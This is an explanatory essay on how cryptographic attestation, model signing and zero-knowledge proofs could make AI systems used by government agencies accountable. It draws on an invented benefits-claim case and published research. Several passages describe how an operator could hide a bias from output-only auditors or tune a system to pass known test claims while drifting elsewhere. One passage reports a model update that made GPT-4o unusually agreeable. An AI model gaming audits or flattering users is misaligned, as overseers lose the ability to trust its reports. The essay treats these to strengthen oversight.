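# Cryptographic attestation and democratic accountability for AI systems

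## Democratic accountability and the parts of an AI system that can be checked

Cryptographic attestation is a family of methods that let outsiders check facts about a computer system without taking its owner's word for them. In the narrow sense, an attestation is a signed, verifiable statement about what a piece of software is or what a computation did. Phone makers and cloud companies have relied on such statements for years. Researchers now propose the same methods for AI, partly because governments use AI models to make, or help make, decisions about people. The political theorist Zeynep Pamuk reports in *Beyond Transparency* that a 2020 survey found 45 percent of 142 US federal agencies had experimented with machine learning in work such as adjudication and enforcement.

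Cryptographic attestation can provide evidence about a file of code, a trained model, a single computation or the result of one test. Advocates hope an agency could use it to prove to the public that its AI system obeys the law, but laws mostly concern how a system behaves in all the cases it may meet, including untested ones. Even perfect evidence changes little unless somebody has the right to demand it and the power to act on it.

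### Accountability as a relation

The word "accountability" comes from bookkeeping. In 1085 William I made the property holders of England declare what they owned, and royal agents listed it in the Domesday Books. Now officials render accounts to citizens. Mark Bovens traces this history in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) and gives a narrow definition of accountability that many later writers use. He defines it as a relation between an actor, such as a minister or an agency, and a forum, such as a court or a parliament. The actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum, which can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may then face consequences.

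Scholars have disputed whether the last step belongs in the definition. Bovens includes it because the possibility of consequences separates being held to account from the "non-committal provision of information". The consequences need only be possible, so a forum that questions an agency and finds nothing wrong has still held it to account. They can be formal, such as a fine or a minister's resignation, or as informal as having to explain oneself on television. They also need not come from the forum. An ombudsman usually cannot force an agency to do anything, but can expose a failure to a parliament that can.

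Democratic accountability also requires that citizens or their representatives set the standard of judgement and can change it. Bovens describes a chain of delegation from voters to representatives, then to ministers, and then to civil servants and agencies, with accountability running back along the same chain to the voters. In *Beyond Individual Accountability* (2024), Bogiatzis-Gibbons asks that the state's own use of AI be transparent, governed by validly enacted laws that the electorate can influence through fair elections, and overseen by a supervisor independent of the executive.

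Lechterman (2021) argues in *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance* that accountability can verify compliance with norms people have already settled, but cannot tell them what the norms should be. The source of those norms therefore matters. When the pandemic cancelled Britain's school-leaving exams in 2020, the government used an algorithm to predict results. Almost 40 percent of students got lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools lost most. Pamuk notes that the algorithm broke no statute. Even a valid cryptographic proof that it had run exactly as specified would not have settled the dispute, because the public objected to the specification.

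Transparency, auditability and trust are distinct from accountability, though people often use the words interchangeably. Transparency means that information is open. Bovens considers it necessary for accountability but not sufficient, because information can be public without any particular forum examining it. An auditable system has records that let someone confirm claims about it and trace a harm to its cause. *Private, Verifiable, and Auditable AI Systems* (South, 2025) pairs auditability with verifiability, the ability to confirm that a particular claim about a system holds, often by technical means. A system can have both properties in a country with no auditor. Trust is an attitude, and Pamuk doubts that a government can earn it by disclosing information its audience cannot evaluate. Cryptographic checks reduce the amount of trust a person needs, but the verifier must always believe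 some root of trust (a key, a manufacturer or an institution) without further proof.

### A refused claim

Suppose a parliament forbids its benefits agency to use nationality in deciding claims. The agency has too few caseworkers, so it buys access to a company's AI model. The model is closed, meaning that the company runs it on its own servers and keeps its weights secret. The weights are the learned numbers that, with the code that runs them, determine the model's output. The agency sends in each claim file and gets back "grant" or "refuse" with a paragraph of reasons. The agency refuses one claimant who has a foreign passport. The letter cites a mismatch between income and declared rent and does not mention nationality.

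The case is invented, but Bogiatzis-Gibbons cites real welfare programmes, in Kentucky and in the Indian state of Telangana, where error-prone AI wrongly flagged people for fraud. The claimant would want to know:

- Which system decided the claim, and is it the one that the agency examined before buying?
- Did the file that reached the model contain nationality, either as an entry or somewhere in an attached document?
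- Did something else stand in for nationality, such as a place of birth or a foreign bank account?
- Would the same file with a different passport have led to a different answer?
- Did the agency decide everyone's claim under the same rule, fixed in advance? (Lawyers and computer scientists call this procedural regularity.)
- Who chose the rule and the model, and who can order a fresh decision?

These questions need different kinds of evidence. Which system was used and what the claim file contained are facts about files and machines. Testing whether a different passport would have changed the result for this one file takes a second run of the model, and a proof can cover a single run. Whether a different passport could ever change the result, for any claimant, is a question about the model's behaviour across cases. The last question is about people and offices, and it can't be answered by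 computation.

A parliament would ask for more than the claimant does. Pamuk lists five aspects of an algorithmic decision that a government could justify: the outcome in the individual case, the decision rule, the choice of what to optimise, how the algorithm is trained towards that goal, and the effects on society at large. Most technical explanations deal with the first two. Pamuk thinks the other three matter more to a public that wants to contest a system, because they expose choices that officials made. Even in the agency's case, where the law forbids the "use" of nationality, somebody must decide whether considering a foreign bank account counts as using it.

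### The parts of a serving system

A model answers a claim only as part of a larger system. South distinguishes an AI model, the trained mathematical engine, from an AI system, the application around it. ChatGPT, for example, is a system, and GPT-4 is a model inside it. The serving system is everything that turns a request into an answer. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) lists its components. The main ones appear below, each with an example of how it could bring nationality back into the agency's decisions.

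| Part | What it does | How nationality could get in |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Turn the text of the claim into a probability for each possible next word | The company trained them on old decisions in which caseworkers counted nationality against people |
| System prompt | Gives the model standing instructions before each claim | One line advises extra care with foreign documents |
| Tools | Let the model search files or query databases | A lookup in the residence register returns citizenship |
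| Filters | Block or rewrite inputs and answers | A separate fraud detector stops some grants |
| Sampling rule | Picks the actual next word from the probabilities | A small adjustment favours "refuse" for some files |
| Routing | Sends each request to one of many servers or models | Files with foreign addresses go to a cheaper model |

Ristea and Mavroudis also count the serving software and the hardware, which can affect a model's answers. In August and September 2025, faults of this kind degraded the answers of Anthropic's model Claude. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) reports that a routing error sent some requests to servers set up for much longer texts, affecting 0.8 percent of requests to one model at first and 16 percent in the worst hour. A separate fault in a compiler, the program that translates code for the chips, sometimes made the sampling step drop the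 most probable word. Inspecting the weights would not have revealed the compiler fault. On April 16, 2026, Anthropic added a system prompt instruction telling Claude to be less wordy. It withdrew the instruction four days later after finding that, combined with other prompt changes, it hurt the quality of code. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reported that the weights behind Claude Code, the affected product, had not changed.

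A model's name, even a dated one, does not specify these parts exactly. Over two months in 2026, Ristea and Mavroudis sent OpenAI the same prompt with the same settings under six model names and collected 69,600 values of a field that OpenAI described as identifying the configuration behind each answer. The most stable name, a dated version from May 2024, returned 37 different values, and the most common accounted for only 18.8 percent of its answers. Another name returned 223 different values. OpenAI never documented exactly what the field tracks, so the counts do not prove that answers changed. But they show that an agency could not use a dated name or the field to establish that the system it tested in spring is the one it uses in autumn.

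Outsiders also cannot tell from the answers alone which part of the system causes a bias. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (Camargo, 2026) gives a short proof. Let *P*(*w*) be the probability that the weights assign to a word *w*, and let *Q*(*w*) be any other set of probabilities the operator wants, provided *Q* gives no chance to a word that *P* rules out. If the sampling step multiplies each *P*(*w*) by *Q*(*w*)/*P*(*w*), users receive words with exactly the probabilities in *Q*. Suppose the company's weights give the claimant's file a 20 percent chance of "refuse" and an 80 percent chance of "grant". The sampling step can make the odds even by multiplying the first by 2.5 and the second by 0.625. An auditor cannot distinguish this system from one whose weights give even odds without adjustment, however many test claims the auditor sends. Camargo calls the result deliberately simple. It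 holds only for an auditor who sees nothing but outputs, and timing measurements or access to the servers may expose the adjustment.

Although it makes little difference to the claimant, a forum needs to know which part of an AI system caused the harm, because different people control the parts. The company trained the weights, while the agency may have written the system prompt. Outsiders struggle to establish who contributed what to an organisation's conduct, and so whom to call to account, which Bovens calls the problem of many hands. Lechterman expects AI to make this problem worse, since a system may draw on data and software from suppliers that its own builders barely know. Evidence of which parts a serving system was using when it made a decision would help, and cryptography offers four basic tools for producing it.

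### Hashes, signatures, commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. Two lawyers can check that they hold the same 400-page contract by each running the file through the same public function, such as SHA-256, and comparing the 64-character results. Changing one comma gives an entirely different result. The protocol in *Attestable Audits* (2025), a proposal for certifying safety tests, requires the function to have two properties. Pre-image resistance means that nobody can feasibly construct a file to fit a given fingerprint. Collision resistance means that nobody can feasibly find two files with the same fingerprint. Collisions exist, since there are more possible files than fingerprints, but finding one for SHA-256 would take around 2<sup>128</sup> attempts by the best general method. If the agency records the hash of the weights at purchase, anyone who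 later holds the file can tell whether it is the same. The hash does not show how important a difference is, because a harmless correction and a complete replacement both produce a mismatch.

A digital signature shows who vouched for a piece of data and that nobody has altered it since. The signer creates two linked keys, keeps one private and publishes the other. Signing combines the private key with the hash of the message. Anyone can check the result with the public key, but no one can feasibly forge it without the private key. For a modern passport, the issuing state signs the data on the chip, and the reader at a foreign border checks the signature against that state's public key. This check exposes a forger who alters the date of birth, but not a clerk who typed the wrong date before the state signed. In the same way, the company's signature on a statement that its model ignores nationality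 would prove only that the company made the statement.

A commitment lets the owner of a secret reveal it later and show that it hasn't changed. A sealed bid works in a similar way, because each builder submits one before anyone opens the others. The owner usually hashes the secret together with a long random number and publishes the result. Without the random number, anybody could guess a short secret. If the agency hashed only the word "refuse", for example, anybody could hash "grant" and "refuse" and see which one matched. The company could publish a commitment to its weights on the day the law takes effect without giving away a trade secret. If a court ordered it to produce the model two years later, the court's expert could confirm that the file matched the published value. The expert would still need other evidence that this file was used to decide the claim.

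A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. For example, a colour-blind man holds a red ball and a green ball that look identical to him. A friend wants to convince him that the colours differ without telling him which ball is which. He hides the balls behind his back, chooses whether to swap them, shows them again, and asks whether he swapped. If the balls were the same colour, she could only guess, and she would be right half the time. The chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is below one in a million, so 20 correct answers should convince him, though he still does not know which ball is red. Software replaces the conversation with a single message that anyone can check later. The company could prove, for example, that it knows weights which match its published commitment and which turn this claim file into this answer, while keeping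 the weights secret. South applies one family of such proofs, called zkSNARKs, to claims about a model's performance and fairness. A proof covers only the statement its author wrote down, so it guarantees nothing about nationality if the statement does not mention it.

### What "embedded in the model architecture" can mean

A demand that compliance be "embedded in the model architecture" can mean three different things, and the evidence a claimant would get depends on which one is meant.

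It can mean a mark or property inside the weights. Developers already train some models to produce telltale outputs for particular inputs, so that the owner can recognise a stolen copy. This is called watermarking. Ristea and Mavroudis point out that these marks serve to tell one model from another and are designed to survive later changes to the model. The agency needs nearly the opposite, because a mark that survives retraining would still be there after someone had retrained the model to penalise foreigners, whereas a hash would no longer match. A developer could also try to train indifference to nationality into the weights, perhaps by showing the model pairs of files that differ only in the passport. But an outsider could not tell from the weights whether the training had worked, so the question of how the model behaves would remain.

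The phrase can also mean a model whose computation takes relatively little work to prove. Here "architecture" has its technical sense, the pattern of operations that the weights feed into. Many zero-knowledge systems express a computation as additions and multiplications of whole numbers. The large matrix multiplications in a neural network translate easily, while comparisons, exponentials and the rounding of decimal fractions take many extra steps. A designer can replace these harder operations with simple polynomials or restrict the weights to small whole numbers, usually at some risk to accuracy. This reduces the computation needed for a proof without changing what the proof establishes, and the model can still discriminate as easily as any other.

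Most current proposals add checks around a model without changing the model itself. In Ristea and Mavroudis's design, the provider runs the model in a trusted execution environment, a region of a processor isolated from the machine's owner. The provider commits to the weights and settings at the start and signs every answer with a key tied to that hardware. *KNOX* (2026) extends the idea to AI agents that act in several steps, with a signed statement for each model call and each decision to allow or stop an action. Its first statement ties the policy in force to the user's prompt, the permitted system calls and the applicable regulations, so that nobody can later substitute a less strict policy. From such records, the claimant could learn which weights, prompt and sampling rule produced the refusal, but the records would not show that the refusal was lawful. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation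 Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), a proposal for public funding decisions, makes the same distinction. It argues that attestation helps make the process transparent and helps people contest outcomes, while non-discrimination depends on the training data and on how officials write the scoring criteria.

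## Proving that one announced rule was applied to everyone

The claimant with the foreign passport may suspect that somebody singled the claim out. To answer the suspicion, the agency would have to demonstrate procedural regularity, which Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017), in *Accountable Algorithms*, define as deciding "under an announced set of rules consistently applied in each case". They describe how an agency could prove this while keeping the rule itself secret. The property has four parts:

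- The agency used the same rule for every decision.
- It specified the rule fully, and recorded it reliably, before it knew whose cases it would decide.
- Anyone who holds the rule and the inputs can reproduce each decision.
- No interested party controls any random input.

Requiring the rule to be fixed early guards against rules written with one person in mind. A tax authority that gives extra weight to one postcode, one gender and one birth month may have singled out an individual without naming them, even if it applies the rule consistently to everyone. The US Supreme Court relied on the same idea in 1894, when it held that a woman had received due process because general laws, not laws made to affect her individually, had determined her rights.

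### Why publishing the code does not settle it

Kroll and colleagues argue that publishing an agency's source code is neither sufficient nor necessary to prove that it applied its announced rule to everyone. Code is hard to read, even for experts. The security flaw Heartbleed, which endangered most internet users, went unnoticed for two years in code that anyone could inspect, and the leading commercial tools for finding that type of error missed it. Source code is even less informative for machine learning systems, because it contains the method of learning, while the rule that decides cases is learned from the data.

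Even a claimant who could read and understand the rule would not know whether the agency had used it. The agency's log of its decisions is weak evidence, since the log is an ordinary file that the agency can rewrite. People who check only their own cases also cannot discover that the agency bent the rule in somebody else's favour.

Disclosure can also do harm. A tax authority that publishes the signs of fraud it looks for teaches evaders to avoid them. The company would lose a trade secret, and the claim files contain financial and medical details that the agency may not lawfully release. In *Verification Dilemmas in Law and the Promise of Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, Bamberger, Canetti and colleagues (2022) call the choice between revealing too much and proving nothing a verification dilemma. An agency that can prove facts about a secret rule does not have to make that choice. It may still publish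 the rule, and in *Accountable Algorithms* Kroll and colleagues recommend using their tools alongside transparency where it does no harm.

### Commit, prove, open

The rule is *r*, which in the agency's case is the whole serving system. Applying it to one claimant's file *x* gives the decision *y* = *r*(*x*).

Before it decides any claim, the agency publishes a commitment *A* to the rule *r* in a newspaper or official gazette, which establishes the date. After that, it cannot pass off another rule as *r*. The date matters because a corrupt tax authority that wanted to audit a particular person could guess what that person's return would contain and write a rule to catch it. The earlier the authority has to commit, the less information it has for that guess.

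For each claim, the agency then publishes a commitment *B* to the file and a commitment *C* to the decision.

At this point the agency could still have sealed a meaningless file in *A*, or it could refuse to open the commitments when a court asks. Kroll and colleagues compare this with destroying evidence in a lawsuit. A US court may presume that the missing evidence was unfavourable, but it cannot know what the evidence contained.

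The zero-knowledge proof closes most of this gap. With each decision, the agency publishes a proof that the rule in *A*, applied to the file in *B*, gives the decision in *C*. The agency could not produce this proof if it had sealed nonsense. Anyone can confirm that one rule decided every claim by checking that every claimant's proof refers to the same *A*.

If the claimant goes to court, the judge can order the agency to open the commitments, in private if necessary, and an expert can read the rule and rerun it. If the agency destroyed the keys that open the commitments, the judge could only presume that the contents were unfavorable to the agency, but the public would still know that a working rule had existed.

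The proof covers the file the agency committed to, which may not be the file the claimant sent. The agency could easily fix this by giving each claimant the keys to their own *B* and *C*. The file must also include everything that influenced the answer. Kroll and colleagues require a system to record each interaction with its surroundings as an explicit input. If the model looks the claimant up in the residence register, the data it returns belongs in *x*. Otherwise *y* does not follow from *x*, and the agency cannot complete the proof. Proofs also take computing time, and far more for a large language model than for a short program.

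Early commitment would help wherever someone must approve software before it is used. Many US jurisdictions require certification of voting software, and the federal Election Assistance Commission does the testing. Kroll and colleagues note that officials have often installed newer, uncertified versions anyway, under pressure to add functions or fix bugs. They cite *Fitrakis v. Husted*, an Ohio lawsuit over updates to voting systems just before the 2012 presidential election. If every machine had to prove that its count came from the certified software, an updated machine would fail the check. The failure would not show whether the update was a harmless repair or fraud, but officials would have to explain it before the count could stand.

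### A lottery that nobody could replay

Kroll and colleagues work out their method for the US diversity visa lottery, which offered 50,000 permanent residence visas a year to people from countries with few recent immigrants. In 2016, the State Department ran the lottery with a program that grouped applicants by country of birth and put each group in random order. A formula set the number of places for each country, and that many people from the top of the country's list went on to screening.

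Applicants had reason to doubt the results. The Department first announced the wrong winners of the 2012 lottery because of programming errors and lax management. Some applicants also suspected that the Department favoured people useful to the US government. That suspicion could put winners in danger, since others might take a visa as evidence of secret collaboration.

Even the complete code would not have shown whether the published list was honest. The program took its random numbers from the computer's operating system, which supplies different ones each time, so a second run on the same applicants would give a different list and could not confirm the first. A dishonest operator could run the program repeatedly and publish the list they liked best, which would look exactly like an honest one. An applicant with one chance in 100 wins once in every 100 runs on average, and a computer can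 do thousands of runs in minutes.

The repair is to replace all these random numbers with one short number, the seed, and to compute the rest from it with a cryptographic function. The same seed always gives the same results, so anyone who has the seed, the program and the applications can replay the lottery. A simple version would give each applicant *i* a score

score<sub>*i*</sub> = *H*(*s*, *d*, *h*<sub>*i*</sub>)

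and rank each country's applicants from the lowest score to the highest. Here *H* is a hash function, *s* is a number drawn in public, *d* is a number that the Department picks, and *h*<sub>*i*</sub> is the hash of the person's application.

Whoever controls the seed controls the lottery, so Kroll and colleagues recommend mixing numbers from several sources. The Department commits to *d* before anyone applies. Later, independent organisations draw *s* at a public ceremony, perhaps with numbered balls. Neither side can steer the result without colluding with the other, because the Department fixed *d* before *s* existed and the organisations do not know *d*. The Department must also commit to the list of applications before the ceremony. If it could add entries afterwards, it could try small variations in an application until one produced a low score.

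No source of randomness is safe by itself. The 1969 US draft lottery, which selected men by birthday, favoured some months over others. An employee of the Multi-State Lottery Association installed software on the computer that drew the winning numbers, used it to buy winning tickets, and received a ten-year sentence. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes new random numbers every few minutes, but some people distrust them because the institute once approved a random-number generator that very likely contained a National Security Agency back door.

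Once the seed is settled, the Department can prove that its committed program, applied to the committed applications, gives the announced winners. This proof would not have caught every error of the 2012 kind, because it can be valid even if the program is faulty. Somebody still has to compare the code with the statute, which Kroll and colleagues leave to an oversight body with access to the opened commitment.

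The list of applicants is a harder problem, because the Department could invent some of them. Suppose 90,000 people from one country apply and the Department adds 10,000 who do not exist. About a tenth of the winning entries will belong to nobody, and the Department can give those places to whomever it likes, even though the draw among the entries is fair and the proof is valid. Each real applicant can check their own entry but cannot tell whether the other 99,999 are real. Publishing the names would expose applicants who want to keep their applications private. Kroll and colleagues call the invented entries "shills" and point to research on verifiable elections, where officials could likewise add votes from people who never voted. They do not work out a solution for the lottery.

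The benefits agency has no fixed number of places to give away, so it would gain less from inventing claimants. Its records are more likely to omit real ones. If a caseworker turns somebody away by telephone and never enters the claim, there is no commitment and no proof to check.

### Changing the passport and nothing else

Kroll and colleagues note that regularity does not guarantee that practices "are themselves good policy". An agency could refuse every foreigner and still meet all four requirements, as long as it committed to that rule in advance and made no exceptions.

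The proof can also cover some substantive requirements, as long as a second program can check them. The agency publishes the checking program and proves in zero knowledge that the secret rule passes. Kroll and colleagues give the example of requiring that a decision be the same if the person's gender were different. The software computes the decision again with the gender changed and confirms that the answer is the same, and the proof covers both runs.

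For the benefits agency, the statement would be

*r*(*x*) = *r*(*x*′)

where *x*′ is the claimant's file with a different nationality and no other change. If the form offers 200 nationalities, checking them all takes 199 extra runs. Where the rule involves chance, each run must use the same seed, or the answers could differ for reasons unconnected with nationality. The change also has to reach every place in the file that states the nationality, such as a scanned passport or a caseworker's note. The agency might instead prove a fact about the rule itself, for instance that it reads the nationality entry only to compile statistics. This is easier for a program with separate fields than for a language model that reads the whole file as text.

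Such a proof would answer one of the claimant's questions, whether the same file with another passport would have led to another result. It is much less informative when other details in the file indicate nationality. Suppose the rule is to refuse everyone whose wages go to a foreign bank account, and that 40 percent of foreign claimants and 2 percent of citizens have such an account. Changing the passport never changes the result, and the agency can truthfully prove this for every claim, yet it refuses foreigners 20 times as often as citizens. Lenders who are barred from considering race can produce a similar disparity by using postcodes, a practice called redlining.

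Banning such proxies outright would not be simple, because they often carry legitimate information. A foreign account, for example, may be a sign of undeclared income. Ignoring the protected attribute can even make a rule less fair. Kroll and colleagues cite an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork and others, in which a social network looks for fake profiles by flagging unusual names. This works for most users, who come from cultures with a small stock of common names, but it flags real people from some minority cultures where parents prefer unique names. The system could correct this error only by taking a person's background into account.

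Parliament could demand a stronger checker. Under statistical parity, the agency must grant the same fraction of claims from foreigners as from citizens, which a program can count from the committed decisions. But the agency could meet the target by granting the wrong foreigners' claims and refusing the deserving ones. Dwork and her colleagues proposed a different standard, individual fairness, which requires similar people to have similar chances:

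*D*(*r*(*x*<sub>1</sub>), *r*(*x*<sub>2</sub>)) ≤ *d*(*x*<sub>1</sub>, *x*<sub>2</sub>)

Here *r* gives each person a probability of each outcome, *D* measures how far apart two people's probabilities are, and *d* measures how much the two people differ in ways that matter to the decision. Somebody has to define *d*, and if two claimants differ only in where their bank is, deciding whether they count as similar means deciding the original dispute. Both standards also require the agency to know people's nationality, at least while it designs and tests the rule, and the law may forbid that. Kroll and colleagues leave the choice among definitions of fairness to policymakers, and warn programmers not to expect a complete specification, since legislators often leave laws vague on purpose.

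Kim (2017), in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, replies that bias often comes from broader social processes and not from the code, so constraints fixed in advance cannot guarantee its absence. Someone therefore has to keep checking how the system affects people. The two approaches are compatible, and an auditor would benefit from records that the agency could not have altered. However, the protocol lets the agency keep the rule and the files secret. A newspaper or a claimants' association might notice a proxy that the checker's designers had overlooked, but it cannot examine the rule and the files unless someone gets the commitments opened.

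### Secret orders and secret laws

Police investigations depend on secrecy more than benefit claims do. In 2016 Google received 27,850 requests from US law enforcement agencies for data from 57,392 accounts. Many such requests are backed by a federal judge's order, which the court often seals so that the suspect does not find out. The court may also forbid the company to discuss the order. Stephen Smith, a judge who handled these requests, complained that courts forget to lift the seals, so temporary secrecy becomes permanent.

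*Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) describes a system built around a public ledger, a list that participants can add entries to but nobody can delete entries from. When a judge signs an order, the judge posts a commitment to it, along with the date on which the seal expires. When the agency asks the company for data, it posts a commitment to the request and a zero-knowledge proof that the request fits the order, for example because both name the same email address. The company does the same for the data it hands over. Once the seal expires, the public knows that an order exists and can demand to see it. If linking a request to a particular order would reveal too much, the agency can prove that the request fits one of the past month's orders without identifying which.

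This would make some abuses much harder. In 2016 the authorities arrested a Brooklyn prosecutor for forging judges' signatures for about a year to eavesdrop on a love interest. A forged order would have had no matching commitment from a judge, so the prosecutor could not have produced a valid proof.

The ledger also lets the courts publish totals without revealing what any one judge has done. A judge who has signed seven orders against Google splits that count into 12 random numbers that add up to seven, in arithmetic that wraps round like a clock's, and sends one number to each of the 12 regional appeals courts. The appeals courts combine the numbers from all the judges to compute the national total. Even 11 of the courts working together could not recover a single judge's figure. Frankle and colleagues built the software and found that it could handle the whole federal judiciary, about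 900 judges.

Frankle and colleagues acknowledge that technology alone cannot make a log match real events. If the agency logs one request and sends the company another, the company can see the difference and tell the judge. If the two collude and post nothing, the ledger shows nothing wrong. Frankle and colleagues rely on the courts to catch this, since a judge can ask for the ledger entries when the data is used as evidence, but surveillance that never leads to a trial would escape this check.

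In these cases the public can at least read the statute that the judge applies. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* (Goldwasser and Park, 2017) considers governments that keep the rules secret too. Under its protocol, an agency could prove that its hidden records comply with hidden rules, and it could not back-date a record. The public could audit the proofs without learning the contents of the records or the rules. The paper opens with a passage from Kafka about a people whose nobles keep the laws to themselves. The people are convinced that the nobles administer the laws scrupulously, but find it painful to live under laws they do not know. A zero-knowledge proof could give them evidence that the nobles follow the laws, but they still would not know what the laws required, and so could not say whether they wanted them changed.

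## Signed models and the record of where a model came from

The benefits agency can commit to its rule before the first claim arrives and prove that it applied that rule to everyone. But most of the rule is a model that somebody else made, and the commitment leaves open where the model came from. A court might want to establish three further facts about it:

- Identity: these are the files that the company released.
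- Provenance: the company made them in the way it describes, from the data it names.
- Deployment: the model in those files is the one that answers the agency's requests.

Free software can already verify a model's identity, but claims about its provenance still depend almost entirely on trusting the developer. So do claims about its deployment whenever it runs on someone else's servers.

### Signing the files

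Some developers publish their weights, and an agency that chose such a model could run it on its own machines. It would download the files, often from a website that hosts many developers' models, and would want to know that nobody had altered them on the way. In June 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, released a standard for this called OpenSSF Model Signing. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe the format. Signing and checking take four steps:

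1. The developer's software computes a hash of every file in the model, including the weights, the settings and the tokenizer, which cuts text into pieces the model can process.
2. It puts the file names and hashes into one list, the manifest, and the developer signs the manifest. The signature goes into a separate file, so the model itself does not change.
3. If the developer uses Sigstore, a free signing service, the software also enters the signature in a public log, which, like the ledger for secret court orders, allows no deletions.
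4. The agency's software checks that the signature belongs to the developer, hashes the files on its own disk and compares the results with the manifest. A single mismatch makes the check fail.

One signature covers the whole list because a model's files only work as a set. If the developer signed each file separately, an attacker could combine new weights with settings from an older release, and every file would still pass its signature check.

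Ordinary signing requires the developer to guard a private key, and a thief who copies the key can sign anything in the developer's name. Sigstore replaces the long-lived key with a short-lived certificate, which the developer obtains by logging in with an account at Google, GitHub or Microsoft. A thief could still take over the account, but the false signature would then appear in the public log. The log helps only if someone checks it, and Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the documentation for the main signing program, advises developers to watch it for signatures they did not make.

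The chip maker NVIDIA has signed every model in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI). IBM signs its Granite models, though its *Granite trust, safety and security* still describes signing as an experimental feature.

Neither NVIDIA nor IBM now directs its customers to the public log of signatures. NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* tells users to check signatures against a certificate that NVIDIA publishes. IBM used Sigstore for Granite 4.2 and earlier, but switched to certificates with version 5.0. The standard permits both methods. Certificates are familiar to large companies, but the signing program makes log entries only for signatures made through Sigstore. With certificates, outsiders therefore have no public list where they could spot a stray signature.

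CoSAI recommends checking a model's signature straight after the download and again just before the model loads into memory, since somebody could alter the files in between. The signing tools do not enforce either check. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* presents an add-on for Kubernetes, a system that runs software across many servers. The add-on verifies a model before other programs can use it.

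A valid signature shows that the files are the ones the developer signed. If an employee altered the weights after training and before signing, the signature covers the altered weights. CoSAI therefore advises developers to sign once when training ends and again at publication. If the agency adjusts the model on its own data, the hashes of the changed files no longer match those in the original signature. The agency then has to sign the new version itself and refer back to the original signature, so that an auditor can trace the new version to the developer's model.

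### The model behind a name

The agency in the invented case has no files to hash, because it reaches the company's model only through an API, an interface that lets one program use another. The company could sign the files in its storage, but the signature would not show which files its servers had loaded.

In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) measured how much outsiders can find out about changes to deployed AI systems. They define a silent update as a change that materially affects a deployed system's behavior, made without telling the public which version changed and when. They scored nine companies that serve their own models, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek, on 29 questions worth up to 37 points in total. The questions cover version names, change notes, the retirement of old models, and whether published safety tests refer to a version that customers can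 use. Abraham and Bucknall also scored seven hosts, such as Amazon's Bedrock and Together AI, that serve other companies' models. They relied on public documents and ordinary API access, because regulators and customers usually have nothing else.

The nine companies averaged 16.4 points, from 8 for Meta to 23 for OpenAI. One person did the scoring, and a co-author then audited the evidence without scoring again. Meta also restricted access to its API during part of the study. The ranking therefore deserves less weight than the pattern across all nine companies:

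| What the company does | Companies out of nine |
|---|---|
| Offers versioned or dated model names | 9 |
| Publishes numerical safety results | 7 |
| Documents a name that stays fixed to one version | 5 |
| Publishes which version each general name currently points to | 2 |
| Names the exact version it tested, in a form customers can call | 1 |
| Lets an outsider confirm that an answer came from the tested version | 0 |

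The companies test their models, and some publish the results at length. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5, for example, gives detailed scores for systems named gpt-5-main and gpt-5-thinking. Customers can use a version named gpt-5-2025-08-07, but the report does not identify which version produced the scores. Only Anthropic names the version it tested, but some of its figures are the highest results from several internal versions, including some without safeguards.

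General names are even less precise. Over nineteen months, DeepSeek used the name deepseek-chat for ten documented releases. An agency that wrote that name into its contract would have bought a series of different models.

Even OpenAI's dated model names returned many different configuration values in Ristea and Mavroudis's survey, so a fixed name does not guarantee a fixed configuration. They sent all their requests from one account and one internet address, so the variation came from OpenAI's side, though not necessarily from new weights. OpenAI has since deprecated the field that carried these values, and its newer interface omits it, so outsiders now have even less information about such changes.

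Such changes can matter a great deal. In April 2025 users noticed that OpenAI's GPT-4o had become unusually agreeable. OpenAI traced the problem to a training update and reversed the update within four days, but the model kept the name GPT-4o throughout. Ristea and Mavroudis point out that an auditor who cannot tell whether a certificate still applies must either repeat the audit on a fixed schedule or treat every answer as possibly coming from an uncertified system.

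The agency could send the same set of test claims every week, which would probably catch an accidental change. But a company that recognised the test claims could tune its new system to answer them as the old one did. The contract may also restrict this kind of testing. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine companies restrict benchmarking, some through terms that are aimed at competitors but could also cover an independent evaluator. Cohere, which had the second-highest score, bans benchmarking explicitly.

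Replicate, a model host, names each version of a model by a hash of its contents and keeps old versions available. Abraham and Bucknall see this as evidence that companies expose less than they could by choice, not because of a technical limit. That seems right for naming, but a caller still has to rely on Replicate to load the version that the hash identifies. Removing that reliance takes stronger evidence, such as a report from a trusted execution environment.

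Abraham and Bucknall would also impose legal duties after three kinds of change. A jump in what the model can do or refuses to do would require new safety tests. A measurable drift in its answers would require updated documentation. A change to another component, such as the system prompt or a filter, would require a logged notice within a fixed period. If the company told its model to take extra care with foreign documents, the agency would learn that the prompt had changed. But the company would still be reporting on itself, and it could learn to keep the model's answers steady on the reference tests while they drifted elsewhere.

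### Signed receipts for single answers

A company could also sign each answer it gives. Guan (2026), in *AEX*, proposes a way to add signed receipts to existing APIs, partly in response to the spread of unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models. Guan cites an audit that found 17 of these services used across 187 research papers. Of the endpoints tested, 46 percent failed a check of the model's identity.

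With AEX, the customer's request includes a line asking for a receipt. The service hashes the request and the complete response and signs the two hashes together. The customer, who holds both texts, can recompute the hashes and check the signature to confirm that nobody altered either one.

Many services send an answer in pieces while the model is still writing it, and a middleman could drop the last few. AEX links the pieces together:

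*c*<sub>*i*</sub> = *H*(*c*<sub>*i*−1</sub>, *h*<sub>*i*</sub>)

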